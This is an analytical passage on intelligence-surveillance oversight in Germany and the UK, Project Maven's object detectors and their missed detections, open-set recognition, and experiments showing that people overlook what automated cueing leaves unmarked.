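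Feedback from people affected by surveillance doesn't reveal messages the BND missed, because nobody knows to complain about them. The BND must in principle tell people whose data it captured once the surveillance ends, unless it deleted the data immediately. In 2022 the commission considered 16 such people. Four were told, decisions on ten were postponed, and two couldn't be told for practical reasons. People who learn of the surveillance can go to court, and the commission received nine complaints that year about the services' surveillance in general.

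The law relaxes the limits when a life is in danger abroad. In a kidnapping, the BND may search for the telephone number of the person at risk even if that person is German, and the 20 percent limit doesn't apply, though two thirds of the panel must agree to the choice of routes. In 2022 the BND used 43 search terms in five abductions of German citizens and wrote two reports from the results. Lawmakers decided publicly and in advance that missing a message matters more in these cases. In a military filter, the same kind of decision may be made in a settings file without anyone noticing.

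Selectors are harder to approve when another country supplies them. For years the American NSA gave the BND selectors to use at Bad Aibling, a listening station in Bavaria, and the BND passed the matches back. Software screened the NSA's selectors to remove German numbers and addresses. In April 2015 the German press reported that the NSA had also supplied selectors aimed at European governments and companies, and that BND staff had found and rejected large numbers of them. A bare email address doesn't show whose it is or why an ally wants it, so a person checking the selectors can spot a German address much more easily than a French one that shouldn't be targeted.

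The government would not show the rejected terms to the parliamentary committee investigating the affair or to the G 10 Commission. The commission's job was to approve search terms, but the government argued that the G 10 did not cover this interception because it concerned foreigners abroad. The government let Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, read the terms instead, and he concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with the BND. The commission and members of the committee went to the Federal Constitutional Court and lost in 2016, the commission because it had no standing in that type of case. Since a May 2020 ruling, the BND has had to check a partner's search terms carefully before automatically passing on the matches.

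The same questions reached the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court recorded the British committee's finding that people saw only a tiny fraction of what GCHQ collected. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but nevertheless held that the British system, as it stood before a change in the law, had violated the right to privacy. A government minister had authorised the warrants, where the court required a body independent of the executive. The warrant applications had not named the categories of selectors that GCHQ meant to use, and analysts had needed no prior internal approval for selectors linked to identifiable people.

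The judges wanted the outside body to approve the kinds of selector, and someone inside the agency to justify and approve the ones that point to a person. They didn't ask for independent approval of every selector, because agencies add and change terms too quickly. This division is sensible, and it leaves most of the detailed choice with the agency. An independent judge might approve "email addresses of suspected arms dealers" and never learn which dealers GCHQ left off. Britain had by then replaced the old system, and judicial commissioners now review the warrants that ministers issue.

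German law is still changing. In October 2024 the constitutional court found the BND's power to search for cyber threats partly unconstitutional, but let the old rule apply, with conditions, until 31 December 2026 at the latest (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig*). According to the court, the BND had stopped these searches in March 2019. A wider reform of the BND's powers is also in preparation. The Berlin think tank interface reports in an undated paper, *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, that the chancellery and the interior ministry have agreed on a rough timetable. The think tank wants the reform to strengthen the Independent Control Council, which oversees the BND's interception of foreigners abroad.

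## Project Maven and its fixed list of object classes

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for drone video, started with a list of 38 object types. A video detector works from a closed label set, the fixed list of object types it was trained to recognise. To add a new type, engineers have to collect pictures of the object, label them and train the model again. This takes longer than adding a telephone number at a signals agency, which can start using the number as soon as someone approves it.

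### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The figure of 38 object classes comes from the Defense Department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an account of a 2017 talk by Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project. Cukor said the classes represented the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against Islamic State. The article doesn't name them. Analysts and engineers were cleaning up the video, and a data-labelling company was helping staff mark the objects in it. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

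Much of what outsiders know about the following years comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book and retells much of it. In December 2017 the team sent its first algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the troops later found the algorithms somewhat useful for spotting people and vehicles. By 2018 more than 60 sites were using Maven.

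Google supplied some of the early algorithms but let its contract lapse in 2019 after thousands of its employees protested. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

At first, users saw Maven's detections inside whatever program they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 the project worked on its own display with several organisations, including the data company Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps was using it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, called "points of interest". It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the record day.

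By late 2026 the system took in much more than video. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, satellite imagery and maps among Maven's feeds, and cites officials who say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Manson puts the number of feeds at more than 179, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, she compares the display to Google Earth, with white dots on a map that show the elevation, the coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly.

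More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). All the US armed services use it, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. Since October 2026 any Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. A single program is easier to use, but if the old ones missed different things, analysts have lost a chance to notice in one what another left out.

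### The published accuracy figures

Four sets of accuracy figures have come out, and they are hard to reconcile.

| Period | Conditions | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | One week into combat use, on video from ScanEagle drones | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building |
| First models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Early use | Live operations | More than half of detections wrong |
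| Reported in 2024 | Identifying a tank | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers; below 30% in snow |

The first figure comes from the news site Defense One, as repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The second is Manson's, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third is in Kraus's review. Manson published the tank figures, which are for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, in Bloomberg in February 2024.

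An accuracy of 80 percent could mean precision or recall, and only recall would show how many people and vehicles Maven missed. The third row clearly gives precision, and it is less bad than it sounds, since the useful detector in the clip example had a precision of 4 percent. The tank comparison seems to measure recall, though that depends on how the corps ran the test. If it does, Maven missed about four tanks in ten, while soldiers missed about one in six.

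Terrain probably explains some of the spread. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the project first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. A model trained on one landscape learns what a vehicle looks like against that ground, in that light and with those shadows. Snow changes all three, so a tank can be harder to recognize there even though it is on the list of object classes.

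The newer figures, from 2026, are counts of users, pages of text and targets. They show that the system is popular and fast, but none of them measures accuracy. A recall figure for the current models, broken down by object class and terrain, would be far more useful to anyone relying on the map.

### Thousands of targets a day

Manson told GZERO Media that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. "Process" is vague, and the figures are capacities, not counts of strikes. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war. Two years earlier, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of a single night of strikes in Iraq and Syria.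 Those strikes hit more than 85 targets, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

Reviewing 5,000 targets a day for five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts, which is a small number for an organisation with 100,000 users. Whether anyone spends five minutes on each target matters more than the total. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

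A careful targeter who checks the software's list can raise precision by rejecting false detections, but he can't raise recall, and he lowers it whenever he rejects a real target. If the software finds a share $r$ of the targets and he correctly accepts a share $h$ of those, together they find a share $r \times h$ of all the targets. With a recall of 60 percent and a targeter who wrongly rejects one real target in twenty, they find 57 percent. He can find targets the software missed only by looking at something other than the list.

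The software sometimes finds what people have missed. During one raid, an algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation The Intercept published with Airwars, describes another such find that went badly wrong, during the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American sensors were trained on his compound. Maven picked out a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack.

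A man named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Even if his account is right, the detector made no mistake by its own standard, because there was a vehicle and "vehicle" was on its list. It could not classify the people inside as fighters or farm workers.

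### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny, Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths from them in the first period, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the second. The share of strikes in which local people or others reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

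The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, about 0.52 per strike. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so the rise in strikes could mean that Maven worked as intended, but there are other explanations. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Approval of strikes also moved down the chain of command, and the military used contractors more.

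The dates don't line up well either, because about nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules. Troops in Somalia also disconnected the first algorithms, so Maven did not begin to have an effect on the date it arrived. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Airwars depends heavily on local reporting, which can miss deaths or get them wrong. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five.

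The Intercept concedes that its data can't establish AI's role, but these numbers support its narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. Maven's defenders have no better evidence for their own claims. One team member argued that earlier adoption would have saved the ten civilians an American drone killed in Kabul in 2021, in a strike that didn't use Maven. That may be true, but there is no way to test it.

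The Somalia study provides very little evidence about missed detections because it starts from strikes. If Maven failed to detect a group of fighters, nobody struck them, and Airwars had nothing to record. But if neither the software nor the analysts detected a civilian near a target, that person may appear in the data as a death. Airwars can't tell such a death from one in which the operators saw the civilian and fired anyway, or mistook the civilian for a fighter. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need the video, Maven's output for it and the log of what the operators looked at.

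### How a closed label set hides an object

The Pentagon doesn't publish the design of its models, but most detectors of this general type work in a similar way. The model picks out regions of an image that might contain something. For each region it computes a raw score $z_k$ for every class on its list and one more, $z_0$, for background, meaning "nothing of interest here". It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

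$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With 38 classes, $K$ is 38 and the model has 39 possible answers. "Something I haven't seen before" isn't one of them.

Training makes this worse for objects that appear in the training images but aren't on the list. Labellers draw boxes only around listed objects. The training program then treats any region that doesn't overlap a box as background and adjusts the model to give it a high $z_0$. If 500 training images show a donkey cart, which isn't on the list, each one trains the model to treat donkey carts as background.

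In November 2003, insurgents in Baghdad fired rockets from donkey carts at the oil ministry and two hotels. The table gives results for a hypothetical detector, with only four classes and a detection threshold of 50 percent, that is shown a clip of a cart with rockets under a tarpaulin. The second column gives the result if unlabelled carts were common in the training images, and the third gives the result if the images contained no carts.

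| Answer | Carts unlabelled in training | No carts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 69% | 9% |
| Lorry | 15% | 69% |
| Car | 9% | 15% |
| Person | 6% | 6% |
| Building | 1% | 1% |

In the second column no class reaches 50 percent, so the software draws no box and puts no dot on the map. An analyst who searches the stored detections for that road next week will find no entry for the cart. Lowering the threshold to 15 percent would make the cart appear, labelled as a lorry, along with everything else in the archive that scores at least 15 percent as a lorry.

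In the third column, the cart gets a box but is mislabelled as a lorry. This is the better mistake for triage, because an analyst who opens the clip to check the lorry will see a cart and may wonder what is under the tarpaulin. If the analyst is clicking "accept" at speed, however, the map will wrongly show a lorry.

An analyst may also see the cart by accident. If a man is leading it, the detector may draw a box around him, and the clip then gets through as a sighting of a person. Unlisted objects that travel with listed ones have a fair chance of being seen, but a cart left at the roadside overnight does not.

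If the detector misses a lorry under netting, a tester who watches the discarded clips can count it as a missed detection and add it to the next training set, because lorries are on the list. But testing usually starts from the same list as training. A tester told to look for the 38 classes will count the clip of the cart as correctly empty, and measured recall can reach 100 percent even though the system discarded a clip showing rockets. To find this error, the tester has to ask whether a clip shows anything that matters, and that takes someone who knows the war as well as the software.

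### Rejecting and naming unknown objects

Computer scientists call the wider problem open-set recognition. Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave it a formal definition and a measure of how far a test departs from the closed case:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{test}}}}.$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ the number the system has to recognise, and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number that appear when it runs. Engineers usually test a classifier with openness at zero, as when all three numbers are 38. If $N_{\text{test}}$ rises to 200 and the other two stay at 38, openness is about 0.43. In a real village nobody knows $N_{\text{test}}$, so the formula is more useful for designing experiments than for describing a battlefield.

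The paper also explains why ordinary classifiers are so confident about unfamiliar objects. Each image can be represented as a point in space, with the training images of lorries in one cluster and everything else in another. A simple classifier draws a flat boundary between the clusters and labels everything on one side a lorry, including points very far from any lorry it was trained on. The paper calls the danger of labelling this empty region "open space risk", and describes a classifier trained to keep that risk low as well as to get the training examples right. This classifier adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only points between the two count as lorries. This excludes much of the empty region, although the slab between the boundaries still extends infinitely in the other directions.

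Detectors have both forms of the problem. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija et al., 2020) found that detectors often labelled unknown objects as known ones with high confidence, even though they were trained to reject everything not on the list. This is the error shown in the third column of the cart table.

Adding an "unknown object" answer and showing those items to a person would produce too many alerts, because nearly everything in drone video is an object that the model has no class for, such as wells, water tanks, goats and washing lines. If each of the 100,000 clips in the earlier example showed ten such objects and the software flagged only 1 percent of them, there would be 10,000 alerts. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 300 hours, and the unit in that example could manage only 260 clips. Staff would have to narrow the unknowns further,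 for instance to those near a military site or those that weren't there the day before, and each such rule would be another filter that misses some important objects.

Open-vocabulary detectors take a different route. Engineers train a model on huge numbers of pictures with captions, so that it turns an image region into a list of numbers $v$ and a phrase into a list of numbers $t$ on the same scale. The score is how closely the two point in the same direction:

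$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}.$$

An analyst can then type "donkey cart" and get boxes around things that resemble one, even if nobody has labelled a cart, which is an improvement on retraining. This works less well on aerial images, because most captioned photographs show objects from the side and close up, and a cart seen from above may be a few dozen pixels across.

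Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested open-vocabulary detection on aerial images in *Toward Open Vocabulary Aerial Object Detection with CLIP-Activated Student-Teacher Learning*. On classes with no labelled training examples, their detector reached a mean average precision of 46.5 percent, 21 points above the best earlier open-vocabulary detectors. Average precision combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds, so 100 would mean finding every object with no false alarms. A detector scoring 46.5 could help an analyst who is searching an archive and expects to sift the results, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a road is clear.

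These tests are also easier than wartime use, because the researchers supply the names of the new classes, while an analyst has to think of them. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever labels the analyst types, so it has the same weakness as the signals agencies' search terms. An analyst who has never heard of rockets on a donkey cart won't search for them.

### What an adversary can do with the list

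An opponent who knows roughly what a detector recognises can try to look like something else. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an example from a training exercise. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, was on the red team, which plays the enemy. His team used an AI system to search a hotel's camera feeds for members of the other side. One of them evaded it by leaving through a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise.

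The system failed to match him. It moved that camera's feed down its list and moved up feeds with higher-confidence matches. Later a cue from another sensor suggested that he had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him because he carried his weight unevenly as he walked.

Talbert writes that "nothing had malfunctioned", and in the narrow sense he is right. The system presumably still registered a person at the door, but that person only weakly matched the patterns it had learned for the people it was tracking. Because it ranked feeds by confidence, the weak match lowered the rank of the whole feed, and anything else that happened at that side exit would have been ranked just as low. The team recovered because the second sensor had a different blind spot and the system had kept the recording despite ranking it low.

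The participant offers this single anecdote as an illustration and gives no date, place or error rate. It does show that evasion can take little effort, since the man in the hotel only had to lower his head and needed no knowledge of the software. An enemy who watches which vehicles get bombed can learn much more about how to avoid detection. With a closed label set, what the enemy learns also stays useful until someone notices the gap, gathers examples and retrains the model.

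Decoys exploit the list by presenting the detector with objects that resemble its listed classes. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese army exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which dummy artillery and misleading movements drew the opposing force's strikes while the real weapons moved freely. The opposing force lost about half its strength. Talbert doesn't establish that an AI system chose that force's targets, so the accounts are better evidence that decoys work, which armies already knew, than that they work especially well on software.

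There is reason to think they might. In the clip example, analysts with nine hours get through the top 260 clips and find 60 targets. If an enemy puts out enough dummies to fill 130 clips, all scoring higher than anything real, the analysts spend half their time on dummies and watch only the best 130 of the other clips. If the targets were spread evenly through the original 260, they would find 30. Good detectors put more of the real targets near the top, so the loss would probably be smaller, but the enemy can build more dummies. Analysts may well recognise every dummy as plywood, but by then they will have spent two minutes on each clip, and the clips pushed down the list will still be unwatched.

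## Experiments on what readers miss when software marks images for them

In automated cueing, software marks a place or an item for a person's attention and hides nothing. Maven's early detections worked like this, since its users could still watch the rest of the drone video. Cueing looks much safer than a filter because the analyst can still catch what the software misses.

Suppose the software marks a share $r$ of the targets, and the analyst notices a share $h_m$ of the marked ones and $h_u$ of the unmarked ones. Together they find

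$$r\,h_m + (1-r)\,h_u.$$

A filter that hides unmarked material makes $h_u$ zero. All the extra safety of cueing over filtering therefore comes from the second term, which depends on how well people search the unmarked material once marks appear.

An omission error is a person's failure to notice something because the software did not point it out. Psychologists contrast it with a commission error, in which a person follows software that is wrong, for instance by accepting a false alarm. Feedback on omission errors is one-sided, as it is for a filter's missed detections. Individual omission errors are also impossible to identify, since an analyst who overlooked an unmarked lorry might have overlooked it without any software. Researchers therefore have to compare people who worked with marks and people who worked without them.

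### A simulated flight and a hidden weapon

In 1999 Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published a comparison of people working with and without an automated aid, written with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). A final report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, describes in detail a study with the same design.

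Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, students had to press the right button in response to 100 events, such as a needle entering a red zone. The needle stayed there for ten seconds unless the student responded. The aid announced events and recommended a response. Experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave no message, and on six others it recommended the wrong action.

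Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but 2.44 misses out of six leave 59 percent, which matches the report's totals.) The aided students also followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six events where its advice was wrong, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

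| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The middle row is calculated by subtraction. It slightly overstates how well the unaided group did, because on events where the aid was silent, any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one. Overall the aid helped, gaining 11 events and losing six. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which events the aid misses, and an aid with a closed label set may miss the most important ones.

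Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this for the US Army. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain, and looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display, on which an arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier. On one trial in ten a nuclear device also appeared, close to a tank or a soldier and never marked. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had.

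Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They missed the nuclear device 28 percent of the time when it appeared near an unmarked soldier and 47 percent of the time when it appeared near a tank marked by an arrow. The arrow may not account for the whole difference, because tanks and soldiers look different and only tanks were marked. Each trial also ended when the participant reported one object. Participants who found the device near a tank did so slightly faster than others found the tank, which suggests that participants reported whichever object they saw first, and that those the arrow led to the tank first had no chance to report the device.

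The arrow made people much faster at finding mines but not significantly more accurate. It mostly saved them time, which they could not use for a second look in this experiment. Nothing formally ends an analyst's search in this way, but a queue of further clips has much the same effect.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

For decades, radiologists have used marking software, known in medicine as computer-aided detection (CAD), on mammograms (breast X-rays), and researchers can check the radiologists' answers against biopsies and later scans. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. They chose cases on which the software did badly, and for 20 of the 30 cancers it had marked nothing or only the wrong places.

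The readers found only 52 percent of the cancers on average, which surprised the researchers. To test whether the cancers were just very hard to see, the researchers showed the same films without software marks to 19 other readers, who did significantly better. The gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

The second study was an afterthought, so the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers who had the marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who didn't have them. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the group with more radiologists found fewer cancers.

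Another comparison gives separate figures for marked and unmarked cancers. Patient Care, a medical news site, reported that radiologists found 63.2 percent of the cancers that appeared within a year when they worked without the software, and 62 percent when they worked with it. The small difference hid two different effects on visible masses:

| Share of cancers that radiologists found | Without software | With software |
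|---|---|---|
| Masses the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Masses it left unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

The miss rate for unmarked masses rose from 62.6 to 69.9 percent, while the rate for marked masses fell by only 0.4 points. At those rates, software that marks a share $m$ of the masses leaves the overall miss rate unchanged when $0.4m = 7.3(1-m)$, which happens when it marks about 95 percent of them. The 0.4-point gain is also small enough to be chance, in which case no level of marking would help these readers.

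Other readers have found more cancers with the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old scans that screening had passed as clear, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 percent of their readings of those 31 scans, up from 32.2 percent without it. But they also called back 23.9 percent of the women without cancer, up from 16.9 percent.

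Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgments, separates how well a reader can tell two things apart from how readily the reader says yes. Write $H$ for the share of cancers a reader calls back, $F$ for the share of healthy women, and $z$ for the function that turns a share into its position on a normal curve. The ability to tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The pooled figures give a $d'$ of 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. Pooling 19 people can hide differences between them, but on this evidence the marks made the readers call back more women, both with and without cancer, and didn't make them better at recognising cancer. The extra callbacks may well be worthwhile when the alternative is a missed cancer, though a hospital could get much the same result by telling its readers to be less strict.

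### Searching less, relying on the software, or judging more strictly

Marks might cause omission errors by leading people to look at less of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested this in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* by tracking the eyes of 47 people with no special training. The participants looked for a letter T among many Ls, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation* (2012). When the image had marks, they spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest less completely. Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, quotes the researchers as saying that the marks helped with marked targets about as much as they hurt with unmarked ones.

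Another possible explanation is that people rely on the software to notice things for them. In the flight task, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44). Students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. This explanation is compatible with the eye-tracking result, since people who expect the software to find things have a reason to look around less.

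If readers instead apply a stricter standard to unmarked areas, they look at an area, see something doubtful, and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* (Barnes, 2008) describes an exchange at a 2008 conference, where a speaker said that marks make people more suspicious of the marked area and a radiologist in the audience replied, "That is exactly what CAD is for." The radiologist had a point, because the absence of a mark is evidence too.

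In an invented example, a lump has a 10 percent chance of being cancer, and the software marks 90 percent of cancerous lumps and 20 percent of harmless ones. If it marks this lump, the chance of cancer rises to 33 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 1.4 percent, and a doctor who follows up anything above 5 percent can reasonably skip the follow-up. But if the software marks only a third of cancers, as it did on the British films, an unmarked lump still has an 8.5 percent chance of being cancer. A doctor who believes the 90 percent figure will dismiss a lump that needs a biopsy.

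Even a correct average can mislead. In the Patient Care report, radiologists working without software found 83 percent of the masses that the software would have marked but only 37 percent of the others, so people and software tended to miss the same ones. The software may leave a very faint lump unmarked whether or not it is cancer, so the lack of a mark gives the doctor almost no information when the doctor most needs help.

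In the flight task, a needle was either in the red zone or not, so a stricter standard can't explain why students with the aid missed so many more of these events. Drew's eye-tracking result also points to less searching, because readers who only judged unmarked areas more strictly would still have looked at them.

With mammograms, readers probably both search unmarked areas less and apply a stricter standard there. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people searching mammograms were more likely to misidentify a mass when it fell outside the software's marks, which would fit either explanation. Drew and Williams (2017) report in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* that only about a third of the lung nodules missed in cancer screening are ones the readers' eyes never settled on. Readers looked at the other two thirds and still didn't report them, even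 without software marks. An experiment that tracked readers' eyes and also counted their false alarms in unmarked areas would better separate the two explanations, because a stricter standard should reduce both the finds and the false alarms there.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The obvious remedy is to have people judge the image before they see the marks. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to do this, and the readers with marks still did worse. But the marks were on a paper printout beside the films, so readers could look at them early. A system that withholds the marks until the reader records a judgment might work better than an instruction, but it would lose most of the time the software saves. A drone analyst who must watch all the video before seeing the marks needs as many hours as an analyst with no software.

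Skitka tested several remedies at once in a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told they must verify every message from the aid, and some received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each message. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and none of the remedies significantly changed that number. The explanation did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six under the usual training to 2.59.

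This difference makes sense because people can learn from a warning to check a message in front of them, but when the aid misses an event there is no message to check. To catch the event, they have to keep searching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. A more forceful warning might work better than this one did. Having a second crew member didn't help either, perhaps partly because the experimenters had given the co-pilots multiplication problems to solve. Watch floors often rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses, and that person usually has other work too.

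In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people detected unexpected targets more often when the marks beside them were only partly reliable. This suggests that as a detector improves, its users may stop looking for the targets it still misses.

A hypothetical example shows how far this could go. Suppose analysts notice 95 percent of marked targets. With a detector that marks 60 percent of targets, they stay alert and notice half of the unmarked ones, for a total of 77 percent. With a better detector that marks 90 percent, they have learned to trust it and notice only a fifth of the unmarked ones, for a total of 87.5 percent. The better detector is still the right choice, but seeing the unmarked parts of the image now adds only 2 percentage points to the total, compared with 20 with the first detector.

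Some researchers tried showing people which parts of an image they had already looked at, so that they could search the rest. Drew and Williams found in six experiments that this feedback didn't improve people's searches. Peltier and Becker (2017) reached the same conclusion in another laboratory, in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. These experiments studied searching in general and didn't test software marks, but the feedback should have helped if people only needed to know where they hadn't looked.

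### From the laboratory to the watch floor

Most of these experiments used students, still images or both, and software from the 1990s and 2000s. But professionals are affected too. Alberdi's readers all worked in breast screening, and Skitka reports that automation bias, the general name for this kind of over-reliance, remained a problem in a parallel study of two-person pilot crews. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also covers omission and commission errors by pilots in computerised cockpits. Skill may give some protection. Barnes reports that readers who were better at recognising cancers without the software were less likely to change their answers because of a wrong mark.

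The effect varies far more in size than in direction. On unmarked items, students did 38 percentage points worse in a simple gauge task, and radiologists did about 7 points worse on real cancers. Neither figure should be applied to drone video. Marks also don't always make people hurry. Radiologists searching scans of the colon found polyps sooner with marks but spent longer on the scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). Analysts might do the same if they have enough time, but probably won't when they have a queue.

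What people take a mark to mean can also change over months of use, which a two-hour experiment can't capture. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020), a paper by an Air Force major, describes a sensor that highlights anything unusual for an analyst to review. If commanders repeatedly order strikes on what it highlights, everyone involved may start to treat it as a threat detector, although its specifications haven't changed. Hart presents this as a possibility, not a measured result. If it happens, people will assume that unmarked places are safe, which the sensor was never able to establish.

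Hart also points out that an adversary might tamper with the input so that the software misses activity an analyst would normally catch unassisted. The hospital experiments on finding tumours involve no adversary, so they measure only what people overlook when the software fails by accident.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that over-reliance on an AI system can erode a user's ability to control it meaningfully. A unit could measure over-reliance among its own analysts by giving the marks to only half of them, as the researchers did. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of targets missed by the software that analysts notice, each group would need about 390 such targets, assuming the conventional 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent significance level.

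In the earlier clip example, the looser setting missed 10 targets in every 100,000 clips. The two groups would together need almost 8 million clips, or about 260,000 hours of watching at two minutes a clip, and someone would have to know where all the missed targets were. Laboratories avoid this by putting many targets in their tests, but that makes the tests less realistic, because people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare.

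## Rare targets and planted test images in airport baggage screening

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Psychologists have studied it largely with airport security in mind, because a screener can examine X-rays of bags for years without seeing a bomb. The effect also matters for triage software, because a filter changes how rare targets are among the items a person sees.

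### How many rare targets people miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. People still missed rare targets more often when the researchers mixed several kinds of target so that roughly half the pictures contained something to find. They missed 11 percent of the kind that appeared in 44 percent of pictures, 25 percent of the kind in 10 percent, and 52 percent of the kind in 1 percent.

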